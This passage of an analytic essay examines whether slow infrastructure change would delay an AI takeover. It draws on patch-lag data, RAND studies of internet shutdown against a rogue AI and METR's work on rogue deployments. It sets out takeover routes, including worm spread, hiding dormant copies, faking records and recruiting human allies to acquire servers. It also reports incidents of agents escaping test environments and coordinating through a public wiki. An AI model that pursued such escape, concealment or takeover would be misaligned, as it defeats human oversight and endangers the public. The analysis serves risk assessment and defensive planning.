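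The variety of devices may also slow a worm less as it spreads. Anthropic's researchers let small AI models leave notes for later copies. According to Nolan, the first generation completed the setup task 45% of the time, and the best later generation completed it 84% of the time. The internet has billions of devices but far fewer types of device, and many owners buy the same cheap TV box. If a worm's copies can share notes in this way, it has to solve most problems only once for each type of machine.

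## Does slow change hold back defenders too?

A worm can exploit a flaw only while machines still have it, so the damage depends partly on how quickly owners fix them. Patch lag, the time between the release of a security fix and its installation, can be a few hours for a web browser and decades for industrial equipment. If patching is too slow, defenders might try to disconnect machines instead, but that can also require the cooperation of thousands of owners.

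### Why machines stay unpatched for years

Power grids and water systems have some of the longest patch lags, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives several reasons. Many of these systems have to run without interruption, so their operators have no good time to install an update. The company that wrote the software may have gone out of business, leaving nobody to write a fix. Other equipment may depend on one old version of the software, so an update could stop the whole plant. Chrome, by contrast, gets frequent updates and has little patch lag.

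Home routers go unpatched mostly because nobody looks after them. Many households don't know that a router contains software, and a hijacked router usually still provides Wi-Fi. The manufacturer has already been paid and may stop issuing fixes after a few years. The harm often falls on whoever the intruder attacks next, so the owner's private benefit from patching (s in the adoption threshold) is close to zero. Newer routers that update themselves avoid much of this problem while the manufacturer supports them.

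### A small share of machines can carry most of the risk

Suppose that owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines each month. The exposed share after t months is (1/2)^t, which is about 3% after five months. If a share u of the machines never gets an update, the exposed share is instead

u + (1 − u) × (1/2)^t

and it never falls below u until owners replace those machines. The table compares the two cases.

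| Months after the fix | Exposed if every machine can get it | Exposed if a tenth cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | 3% | 13% |
| 12 | 0.02% | 10% |

The machines without updates matter even more over a longer period. With a half-life of one month, a machine that can get the fix waits an average of 1.44 months for it, so ninety such machines add up to 130 machine-months of exposure. If owners replace the other ten after an average of five years, those add 600 machine-months, or 82% of the total. If AI helps owners cut the half-life to one week, total exposure falls only from 730 machine-months to 630, because the ten machines without updates are as exposed as before.

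A tenth is a plausible figure. Arakas and colleagues examined six widely used server programs, including PHP and the Apache web server, on more than 44.3 million internet-facing servers. At least 6 million of them ran a version that no longer gets security updates. Their owners could usually install a newer version, but doing so might break websites written for the old one.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

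About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, soon known as PHP2Shell. Either flaw could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) describes them as discovered by AI. The PHP project said that no workaround was complete and that "updating is the only safe choice" (*Die Rechnung kommt als Patch*, 2026).

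Attackers started before the defenders. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects accounts from several of the companies involved. One of Amazon's decoy servers, which exist to attract attacks, recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the fixes were released. Amazon also found attack code circulating twelve hours before the release. Mass activity began shortly after the release, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). A fix can help attackers as well as owners, because comparing the old and new code shows where the flaw was.

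Yet few of the attacks seem to have worked. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 October that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. Japanese banks had taken services offline as a precaution. On 24 October a decoy server recorded the first confirmed success, and on 26 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA added both flaws to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack. Nobody had reported mass exploitation by then, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described the same pattern. In November the security company Dream reported traces of an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers, some of them in an environment affiliated with the US government.

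The small number of known break-ins is partly due to luck. Tsai quotes a summary of a talk by the computer scientist Steve Bagley, who explained that an attack has to hit the same slot on the server more than once. This is feasible on a quiet test machine, but on a busy website other visitors' requests keep changing the order. A flaw in the same software that was easier to exploit could have done much more damage, so the low count is weak evidence about whether patch lag is dangerous.

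Some owners also moved very quickly. The hosting company DreamHost updated its entire network. *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026) describes securing more than 300 websites in 24 hours, helped by an existing inventory of which server ran which version and automation ready to upgrade them. It also mentions a researcher who took about 19 hours to break into an unpatched server containing $2,000 in Bitcoin as bait, so a well-prepared owner and a skilled attacker worked at roughly the same pace.

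Most owners are less well prepared. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and older got no official release. For three of those versions, the PHP project published corrected source code, which owners or their hosting companies had to build and install themselves. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* examined about 316,500 sites that reveal their version numbers and found only 30% running a current patch of PHP. The most common version, 7.4, lost support in November 2022. HackerTarget's *PHP End of Life (a reminder)* estimated in October 2025 that up to 55% of PHP sites among the million most popular ran unsupported versions. These figures may overstate the danger somewhat, since hosting companies sometimes repair old versions without changing the version number.

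The next critical release came four weeks later, on PHP's regular schedule, and fixed 17 flaws, seven of them critical (Seyfferth 2026, *PHP schließt sieben kritische Sicherheitslücken*). A half-life of one month looks good for a single flaw but poor when new ones keep appearing. If a new critical flaw appears every month and half of the owners install each month's update, at least half of the machines are always exposed to at least one critical flaw.

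### Does AI speed up repair as much as attack?

AI should help defenders most in the early stages of repair, because it can find flaws, draft fixes and test them. The PHP developers learned of their flaws before any confirmed break-in. But somebody still has to review each fix and take responsibility for it, and PHP has only one full-time employee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security*. This bottleneck is mostly a shortage of skilled labour, so it could ease quickly if maintainers come to trust AI to review fixes too.

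Installation is harder to speed up. An AI system could give a small company the kind of inventory and automation that Deniz had, test every update overnight, and reverse any that failed. This would make patching easier for owners who already want to do it, but it wouldn't help a household that has never thought about its router.

Abandoned devices are even harder to protect. An AI might be able to write a fix for a router whose manufacturer has closed, but the router may accept only updates signed with the manufacturer's key, which may have disappeared with the company. In that case, the signature check that blocks malicious updates also blocks the fix. An intruder doesn't need the key if a flaw already lets them run code.

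Age sometimes protects a system. Nobody can open a hand-operated valve over the internet, and a control computer with no outside connection is much harder to reach than one that an engineer can check from home. But the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian nuclear equipment that had no direct internet connection. That attack took great skill, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to make such skill much more widely available. Age also doesn't protect a machine that is online. The flaws in the PHP emergency reportedly went back as far as PHP 5, a version from 2004.

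Inertia in repair therefore helps attackers wherever nobody maintains the machines. It matters little where one company can update them all automatically, and a defender with good AI could well stay ahead there.

### Could anyone switch the internet off?

A government that could not repair machines in time might try to cut the connections between them. Vermeer (2025) examines this idea in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. The paper covers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and threatened humanity and the US government.

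One option uses BGP. A network becomes unreachable if it withdraws its routes, so if all the largest carriers withdrew theirs at once, nearly the whole internet would stop working. The US government would have to control most of those carriers at the same time, but Vermeer thinks most are probably based abroad, and no official list of them exists. Other networks' monitoring systems would also detect such a large disruption and might automatically reverse or filter it.

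Vermeer instead considers the option of misusing the keys behind BGPsec, because its certificate system starts from just five regional registries. Whoever controlled those keys could make networks that use BGPsec reject a carrier's routes, but hardly any networks use it. The slow adoption of a security upgrade has therefore also prevented a potential off switch from working.

Vermeer thinks DNS looks more promising. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the naming system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But there are nearly 2,000 copies of these servers around the world, and resolvers store earlier answers, so names would keep working for a while. Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail after a day. People would then be unable to reach most websites, but an AI that had saved the numerical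 addresses it needed could carry on.

Cutting physical links would be more reliable but far harder. The Internet Society counts more than 1,500 exchange points. Undersea cables carry over 99% of intercontinental traffic, and more than 600 are active or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. Satellites and private links between companies would remain. A more complete disconnection would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous agreement among governments.

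A partial shutdown would make it difficult for the AI to install new copies, but the existing ones could still coordinate. Sending a 27-gigabyte model would take 60 hours at 1 megabit a second, compared with 36 minutes at 100 megabits a second. A written instruction of 1,000 characters would take less than a hundredth of a second even at the slower speed. People would have to find and remove the existing copies without the internet, and many hospitals, banks and power companies would be in trouble by then.

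Vermeer also looks at two options besides shutting down the internet. The more drastic is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and buildings would shield many computers. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack.

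The other is to release AI tools that spread by breaking into machines. Some would use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and others would find and delete it. Such tools would avoid most infrastructure inertia because they would not have to wait for owners' consent. They could also run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only stolen machines. But a tool independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape human control. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the alternatives, though still highly speculative.

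Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning together beforehand. A global shutdown is difficult for much the same reason as the move to IPv6, because too many separate owners would have to act. In this case inertia helps the AI. But a company can disconnect its own network or cut the power to its own data centre without asking anyone. These local measures work best before an AI has spread, and only if the owner is willing to do without the machines.

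### What officials struggled with in RAND's exercises

RAND has also tested how people might make these decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which four groups played senior US national security officials. The scenario began with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

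The players first struggled to work out who had launched the attack. If it was China, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so some looked for steps that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

The four groups also didn't know what to switch off. All of them doubted that the government could order a wide shutdown of connected machines, and they wanted a way to shut down only the riskiest ones. They had no list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, so they started with the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Private companies own many of the machines, and foreign manufacturers built some. A shutdown command sent over the network might not reach a machine that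 the AI already controlled, so some players wanted physical switches.

One group also pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks officials needed to organise a response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but could not agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines. Some thought the emergency might justify it, while others feared people would wreck equipment needed for recovery.

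These exercises can't show how likely such an attack is or whether a better-prepared government would cope, because RAND's researchers wrote the AI's spread into the scenario. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were researchers. The difficulties they met are still informative, because most came from missing lists, authority and agreements. More intelligent software would not have supplied those in a week, but officials could put them in place in advance.

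### The case for hardening infrastructure in advance

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues for making such preparations now. On this view, people do not have to outsmart an AI if they build systems around physical and mathematical limits it cannot get past. For example, an autonomous machine could have hardware that prevents it from acting without a cryptographic key, and a power plant could have a manual shutdown that no network command can override. Measures like these could let people regain control, though at great cost, in situations where they otherwise could not.

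Gruetzemacher also recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when a stock market falls or shut down a nuclear reactor. He thinks they suit accidents best, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to oversee, because disconnecting the agents should stop the problem. An AI that opposes human control could adapt to a cut-off, so he proposes that governments respond to it in planned stages, from closer monitoring up to shutting down critical infrastructure.

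Other preparations would reduce the harm a shutdown does to people. Gruetzemacher gives priority to food supplies, medicines and backup power. A government that knows its hospitals can manage for two weeks without the internet will be more willing to disconnect it. He suggests that these preparations could also deter a rogue AI by making it less sure that a takeover would succeed. That depends on the AI weighing its chances in a fairly human way, so the benefit to hospitals seems the stronger argument.

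He calls these measures politically tractable and says work can begin immediately. His claim is plausible where the owner gains from acting alone. A hospital with backup power is safer in a storm whatever other hospitals do, so s may already exceed c. The claim is less plausible for a shutdown switch in every robot and drone, because thousands of manufacturers would have to build it in and customers would have to pay for it. Hardening is itself a change to infrastructure, so if it needs that many owners to act, it could take as long as other upgrades.

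A shutdown system could also become a target. If one command can stop a country's data centres, an attacker who captured the system could stop them too. CrowdStrike's faulty file showed that a central control point can cause a great deal of damage even without an attacker. Separate physical switches at each site are safer in this respect but slower to use, because somebody has to reach every one.

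### Who does inertia favour in recovery?

Reconnecting machines too early could undo a successful shutdown. Gruetzemacher warns that a rogue AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart when people restore the network. Suppose defenders clean 999,000 of a million infected machines and reconnect them without fixing the flaw that let the infection spread. The remaining 1,000 copies would reach a million again after ten doublings, which would take about 12 days at the pace of Guan and colleagues' worm, or about eight hours at the pace of Palisade's chain if every attempt succeeded. Devices that never get updates would be good hiding places for those copies.

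Some repairs are also physically slow. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a large power transformer can take years to replace, and that an attacker might destroy several by switching thousands of thermostats on and off together. CrowdStrike's customers needed ten days to restore nearly all their machines, even though the internet was working and nobody was trying to stop them.

Old standards would make recovery easier in one respect. Networks still use IPv4 and BGP, so an old router from a storeroom can usually connect to a new one, and engineers already know how to configure it. Each network can also restart on its own, without waiting for global agreement on a new design, and reconnect to its neighbours as they come back online.

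Even so, inertia probably favours the AI during recovery too, because a copy of it can sit on a forgotten device for months, longer than a hospital can go without the network. Backup systems, spare parts and a way to communicate without the internet would reduce that advantage by letting people keep the network off until they had cleaned it.

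## Which AI takeover scenarios does infrastructure inertia slow?

Luke Muehlhauser, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, once predicted that a superhuman machine plugged into the internet would be everywhere "moments later". The blogger Alexander Kruel called this view extreme, and an online argument followed in about 2014. That year, Müller and Bostrom asked experts and the public how they expected AI to develop (*Questionnaire*, 2014). Several claims on both sides of the argument can now be tested.

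### Was "moments later" right?

Kruel objected mainly to the speed of the takeover. He compared a superintelligence with the US National Security Agency, which already had vast amounts of data and thousands of staff. He argued that the agency could not take over the internet within moments even if the president ordered it to, and that an AI would first have to gather the data the agency already held. Kruel allowed that a takeover might be possible within days.

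He also asked how an AI could find flaws in software it had never seen. Suppose someone uploaded a human mind to an alien computer and gave it a billion years to think. When the aliens connected it to their internet, the mind still would not know what programs their other computers ran.

His critics replied that criminals working alone already ran botnets, networks of hijacked computers under one person's command, some with millions of machines. They also thought an AI could do most of the work before going online, because the computers it ran on would use much of the same software as everyone else's and it could look for flaws there. It would not have to attack machines one by one if it could capture the update system of a popular program, such as an antivirus product.

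The objection about unknown software is weaker than it used to be. Guan and colleagues' worm exploited flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended, and AI models now find flaws in open-source software faster than people can fix them. But an AI still has to discover what each machine runs and how its owner has set it up, which was the main reason the worm took days to spread.

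CrowdStrike's faulty file spread in little more than an hour, which supports the critics' point about update systems, but it reached less than 1% of all Windows devices. An AI that captured one update system would likewise spread quickly without reaching every device.

Some of Kruel's critics took "moments" loosely to mean minutes or hours, and one distinguished taking control of a computer from running the AI on it. The critics were right about how fast control can be taken, since a small program can take over vulnerable machines within minutes, as Slammer did. Running the AI on new machines is slower. The AI-driven copies in the 2026 tests took hours or days to spread, even among easy targets, so Kruel's guess of "days" is closer to these results than "moments", at least for the models of early 2026. An AI could also combine the two methods by hijacking many machines with a small program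 and later installing copies of itself on the few that could run it.

Kruel also doubted that an AI could steal as much computing power as it took to render the film *Avatar*, which was 4,000 servers with 104 terabytes of memory. A critic replied that 26,000 home computers with 4 gigabytes each would have as much memory, and that criminals rented out larger botnets for a few hundred dollars a day. The arithmetic is correct, but enough memory does not guarantee enough speed. Anthropic's cluster of TV boxes had enough memory for its model but ran it extremely slowly.

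In another exchange, Kruel listed nine conditions that would all have to hold before an AI could take over the internet. Among other things, the AI would have to hide its actions from its makers, become an expert in computer security, adapt itself to many kinds of hardware, and gain enough from hijacked machines to justify the risk of discovery. If the conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding, the chance of all nine holding would be 0.8⁹, or about 13%.

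That calculation wrongly treats the conditions as independent. An AI that is good enough at security to break into well-defended machines is probably also good at hiding. The calculation also covers only one attempt, and there could be more. If ten AI systems each had an independent 13% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 76%. AI models have since met some of Kruel's conditions in tests, by breaking into unfamiliar machines and setting up AI models on many kinds of hardware. His conditions about secrecy are still open, because nobody has shown that an AI could stay hidden for long while using millions of stolen computers.

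### Rapid spread by intrusion

In September 2026 Amodei revived the old prediction with a longer deadline. He warned that AI agents working together might be able to build a lasting botnet across "the entire internet" within six to twelve months, and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*).

Amodei pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face in July. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a closed testing environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents used a public wiki as a shared message board. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, blamed extremely lax security around the tests and said the agents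 had done what their training rewarded. Sabin notes that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a hacking test with their safety classifiers switched off.

These incidents are good evidence of what AI agents can do, but weaker evidence of what they would do unprompted. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of event. Two have already happened, with AI systems breaking into other people's computers and breaking out of their own test environments. The other two, full escape and the infiltration of an organisation from inside, were still hypothetical as of October 2026.

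A takeover by intrusion doesn't require the AI to replace any network protocols. The AI has to break into machines, which requires nobody's consent, and it can reach more of them by capturing a control point, such as an update server. Its copies have to communicate, but they can do that through existing services, as the agents on the wiki did.

Infrastructure inertia still slows this scenario in places. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that the internet's mixture of networks and technologies makes a single takeover hard to picture. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thought agents could do damage worldwide by compromising only a few widely used software providers. Both can be right, because an AI trying to cause a disaster could concentrate on a few control points, while an AI trying to take over every machine would have to deal with each kind separately,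 including old equipment that has no connection.

Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, described computing power as a "leash" on AI swarms. An ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing to keep running, but a swarm has to run models. The company behind a commercial model can notice the swarm and cut it off, while an open-weight model needs hardware that somebody has to supply. If each copy needs one GPU at $2 an hour, a million copies would cost $48 million a day to run. A worm that hijacks GPUs avoids that cost, but it is still limited by the number of GPUs it can reach.

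Infrastructure constrains the most capable models more. Air and colleagues point out that a rogue frontier system would first have to steal or recreate its own weights, and might then need specialised infrastructure. Companies keep the size of these models secret, but suppose one took up 5 terabytes. Sending it over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 11 hours. Holding it in memory would take at least eight connected servers, each with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. Such servers are much rarer than home routers, and their owners watch them more closely.

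Even a very successful intrusion might not amount to a takeover. An AI that controls a hundred million machines can shut down hospitals and banks, but that alone does not let it govern anyone or stop people from repairing the machines. To hold power, it would have to make people obey by threatening further damage, or use the machines to obtain a more lasting source of power. Infrastructure inertia therefore matters less at the start of this scenario than near the end, when the AI has to reach and keep control of the machines its opponents depend on.

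### A large population of copies

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity through numbers alone, even if no single system were much smarter than a person. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained a human-level system owns enough hardware to run many copies. Karnofsky assumes that such a system arrives around 2036 and uses estimates from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which predicts the computing needs of advanced AI. He calculates that the hardware could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a number equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and do research that let more of them run on the same chips.

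In Karnofsky's scenario, the company itself starts the copies in its own data centre, so the AI doesn't need to spread over the internet. The population could appear as fast as the company could start the programs, without a worm, a stolen password or any change to a protocol.

He considers the objection that people could unplug the servers. He answers that the AIs would look for a "headquarters", meaning property and servers safe from shutdown. They might recruit human allies through promises, money or threats, and have them rent the buildings. They might find security holes in the company's systems and fake the records so that the servers seemed to be doing useful work. If AIs already operated drones and other military equipment, they might defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government.

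Infrastructure inertia does almost nothing to slow these methods, most of which rely on real or fraudulent permission. A human ally who rents a server is an ordinary customer, and messages between headquarters travel over existing services as an overlay. Faking the company's records is intrusion, and it is most useful if the AIs reach the control point that manages the data centre. The scenario depends much more on whether the AIs all share a goal, which Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument, and on whether the company notices.

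An AI outside any company would have to build its population of copies from nothing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), drawing on 2024 work by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, says the AI would have to earn money, acquire computers, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt when people try to stop it. The survey reports that GPT-5, as of August 2025, had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, while estimates put the threshold for autonomous replication at tasks that take a person weeks. Newer models can complete considerably longer tasks than GPT-5 could.

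Getting money may be harder for an AI agent than copying itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent that would pay its own bills and, once it had saved enough, rent another machine to run a copy of itself. As an example of earnings, it cites an AI agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. Renting a single GPU at $2 an hour costs $336 a week, so an agent with those earnings would have lost money if it needed one.

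If each copy instead earned $500 a week and had to save $1,000 to set up another, it would keep $164 a week after paying for its GPU. The population would then double about every six weeks and take more than two years to reach a million. By then the copies would have to bring in $26 billion a year, which banks and tax authorities might well notice. An AI that pays its way grows at about the speed of a business, much more slowly than a computer worm spreads, though better models could earn much more and theft could speed up growth.

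Shutting down such a population completely could still be hard. Shops worldwide sell gaming GPUs, and small providers rent out larger ones and ask few questions. An AI with money could recruit people to buy hardware or register fake start-ups, and could divide its copies into separate groups so that losing one group would not expose the rest. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, made a similar point to ABC News, saying "They can't unplug you" of an AI that runs on a cloud provider's hardware, either as a paying customer or hidden from the customers who are paying.

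METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides the best recent evidence on how close this is. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to stop it. METR expected the robustness agents could achieve to increase substantially within months.

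The companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could have withdrawn without a public announcement before approving the use of its private information. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions, but it stands by those conclusions, which are cautious in both directions. They also fit Karnofsky's argument better than the scenario of an AI accumulating resources on the open internet, because the agents METR studied already had powerful hardware, valuable tools and their developers' permission to use them.

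### A superintelligence that builds its own industry

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI imagine a system far more capable than Karnofsky's. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone. On the book's website, *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization* answers the objection that no single mind could replace the millions of people who keep an industrial society running.

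They argue that once a computer can do something at all, many copies can soon be doing it. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025, shortly after its release. They also argue that a superintelligence could start with existing infrastructure. It could use our computers, take control of our industrial machines, and have existing robots build better robot factories or existing laboratories make its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed us.

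The early stages of this plan use the network as it is. The AI would send designs and orders over existing services, pay people who thought they worked for an ordinary company, and break into machines whose owners refused to cooperate. Access to a factory's control system would give it control of everything in the factory. Old standards help the AI, because a robot that has accepted the same commands for twenty years will accept them from anyone who has the password.

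Later, the AI might want its own communication network, and IPv6 would be most misleading as a guide to how long that would take. IPv6 has spread slowly because thousands of owners have had to change equipment that already worked. A single owner that builds everything new avoids this problem, as Reliance Jio's mobile network showed. An AI that built its own factories could connect them with any protocol it chose and use a converter where it had to reach existing networks.

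Physical infrastructure has inertia too, and it would slow this scenario much more. A factory that makes advanced chips needs machines, chemicals and skilled workers from many other companies. Much industrial equipment has no connection to the internet, so the AI would need people or robots on site to operate it. A superintelligence could plan all this better than we do, but the factory would still have to be physically built.

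How long this delays the AI depends on how fast its industry could grow by building more of itself. That growth rate matters far more to the outcome than anything in the history of the internet. If the industry started with a thousandth of the capacity it needed, it would have to double about ten times, which would take ten years if its robots and factories doubled every year, or ten months if they doubled every month. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would find much faster ways to rearrange matter than ours, which would favour the shorter figure, but nobody has evidence from a comparable system.

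### Handing over control willingly

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay MIRI published as its author's view and not the whole institute's, describes a future in which the AI never has to seize anything. The author expects people to give AI control of the power grid, the financial system and the internet because it runs them better. The author also expects everyone to install the most capable system they can get, so a system will already be running much of the economy by the time it is dangerous.

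The essay supports this with the example of two investment firms that trade using equally good AI. One has a team that studies each recommendation until it understands the reasoning. The other simply follows the recommendations. If the AI trades better than people, the second firm makes many more trades and much more money, and careful firms lose out. The early stages of this have already happened. In 2016 Google used AI from its DeepMind subsidiary to manage server cooling and cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. The essay argues that such improvements soon become the standard everyone expects.

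In a handover, operators give an AI system access to their control points, so no intrusion is needed. The system works as an overlay on the existing network. Each operator can do this alone and benefits immediately, so s already exceeds c in the adoption threshold. This makes a handover much easier to start than a change like BGPsec.

However, infrastructure inertia slows the early part of a handover more than it slows any of the other scenarios, because an AI that waits for permission depends on operators' approval and a worm does not. Most telecom operators still want people to approve an AI system's decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits on adoption also apply directly here, particularly in hospitals and power stations. The trading example is unusually favourable to the essay's argument because a trading firm can measure its profits every day, while a power company that removes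 human checks saves some wages and risks a blackout.

Once the handover has happened, inertia slows the removal of AI instead of its adoption, because the AI is now part of the installed base and many owners must agree to remove it. The essay describes a hospital that saves 100 lives a week, then 200 after it installs AI. Removing the AI would then mean saving 100 fewer people a week, even though the hospital would only be returning to what everyone recently accepted. The loss from going back grows with each better system.

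The adoption model shows why shutdown could stall even if most people wanted it. Suppose an operator loses 10 in output by removing AI, and everyone gains 25 in safety if all operators remove it. An operator that removes it alone loses 10 and stays in danger, because the AI is still running everywhere else. In the simple model, no operator removes it until 40% of the others have. The real threshold could be much higher, since removing a dangerous AI from most places might add almost no safety if it still runs in a few important ones.

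The essay argues that people are unlikely to overcome this. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Electricity had been in use for only about fifty years, but critics said the shutdown would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. Shutting down AI would cost much more, and it would require rival governments to cooperate and people to agree on a danger that some experts would deny. The essay therefore calls "we can just shut it down" a fabricated option, meaning something physically possible that nobody should expect to happen.

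This argument is persuasive about a worldwide shutdown but less so about smaller ones. Vermeer's analysis for RAND reached a similar conclusion about a worldwide shutdown by a different route. The Edison tribute offered no practical benefit, as the essay partly concedes, so the public's refusal shows little about what people would do in an emergency. During the PHP emergency, Japanese banks took services offline as a precaution. Owners will sometimes accept a loss if the danger is specific, the shutdown is short and the decision is theirs alone. A handover meets none of these conditions, because the danger is disputed, the AI would have to stay off indefinitely, and no single owner's decision is enough.

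The world might also keep using several AI systems from different companies, a possibility acknowledged in the essay. Removing one of them would be less difficult because its customers could switch to another, and according to the essay, AI is making such switches easier. Switching helps only if the replacement is safe and the systems do not cooperate with each other.

### How the four scenarios compare

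| Scenario | Kinds of network change | Where inertia slows it | Where inertia does not slow it, or helps the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid spread by intrusion | Intrusion, control points if it captures an update system, an overlay for messages | Varied and offline equipment, few machines able to run large models | Unpatched machines stay open, and nobody can quickly disconnect the whole internet |
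| A large population of copies | Control points inside a company, overlays, some intrusion | Hardly at all, since money, chips and secrecy are the limits | Copies start on hardware that a company already owns |
| A superintelligence with its own industry | Intrusion, control points, overlays, later a new private network | Slow physical construction, machines that need people on site | Old machines accept familiar commands, and a new network has no installed base |
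| Willing handover | Control points and overlays, all with permission | Operators' caution, testing, regulation | Dependence makes the AI expensive to remove |

None of the scenarios requires replacing a core protocol, as the move to IPv6 does. An AI might want a better version of IP or BGP for the same reasons engineers do, but it can take power without one.

### Do slow protocols mean that control changes slowly?

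An AI would not have to change the internet's shared protocols to control the network, so the decades that such changes take, as with IPv6, don't show that a takeover would be slow. Control of the internet has shifted many times while its basic protocols stayed the same. Cloudflare came to serve a large share of the world's websites, and WhatsApp took over much of the world's text messaging, without persuading anyone to replace IP.

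Stable protocols can even make control easier to gain. Software that uses IPv4 works on almost every network in the world, and it will still work next year. If each country had its own protocols and changed them often, an intruder would have to learn them all.

The argument still holds for takeovers that require control of the whole internet. Infrastructure inertia helps keep the internet divided among tens of thousands of owners with different equipment and habits, so an AI would need a long time to take over all their networks. Kruel's doubts about "everywhere" are persuasive for this reason. But an AI seeking decisive power might not need most of those networks. A few cloud companies, some banks and a country's armed forces matter much more than a million household routers.

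A better reply in defense of inertia is that an AI that took over the internet would still need electricity, chips, factories and people who do as it wants to take over the world. Power stations need fuel and maintenance crews, broken GPUs need replacements, and someone has to repair the cables. If those people stop work or turn against the AI, its control of the network may not last long. The definition of takeover requires permanent control, which an AI cannot have while it depends on people who might refuse to help it.

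This reply is strong against the intrusion scenario, in which the AI arrives suddenly and everyone knows it is an enemy. It is weaker against the others. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI copies recruit human allies, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use human industry only until it no longer needs to. In a willing handover, people do not see a takeover happening, so they never withdraw their help.

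Human compliance also has inertia, which can help those who seize power. After a military coup, most civil servants go to work the next morning, because they need their wages and their neighbours need water. They might do the same for an AI that took control of a government's communications and payments. The inertia of power stations and factories should therefore slow an AI trying to replace human industry, but it would do much less to slow one that took command of existing industry.

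### What is delay worth?

A slower takeover is better for people mainly if they use the time to notice it and stop it. Suppose there is a chance q each week that somebody discovers a hidden rogue AI. Over n weeks, the chance that somebody discovers it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table shows how much the same delay is worth with different levels of watchfulness. The values of q are illustrative.

| Chance of discovery each week | After 4 weeks | After 12 weeks | After a year |
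|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 72% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 4% | 11% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% | 5% |

A three-month delay gives people a good chance of finding the AI if they monitor closely, but even a year helps little if they barely monitor at all. Raising the weekly chance of detection from 1% to 10% during a twelve-week delay increases the overall chance of finding the AI more than extending the delay to a year does.

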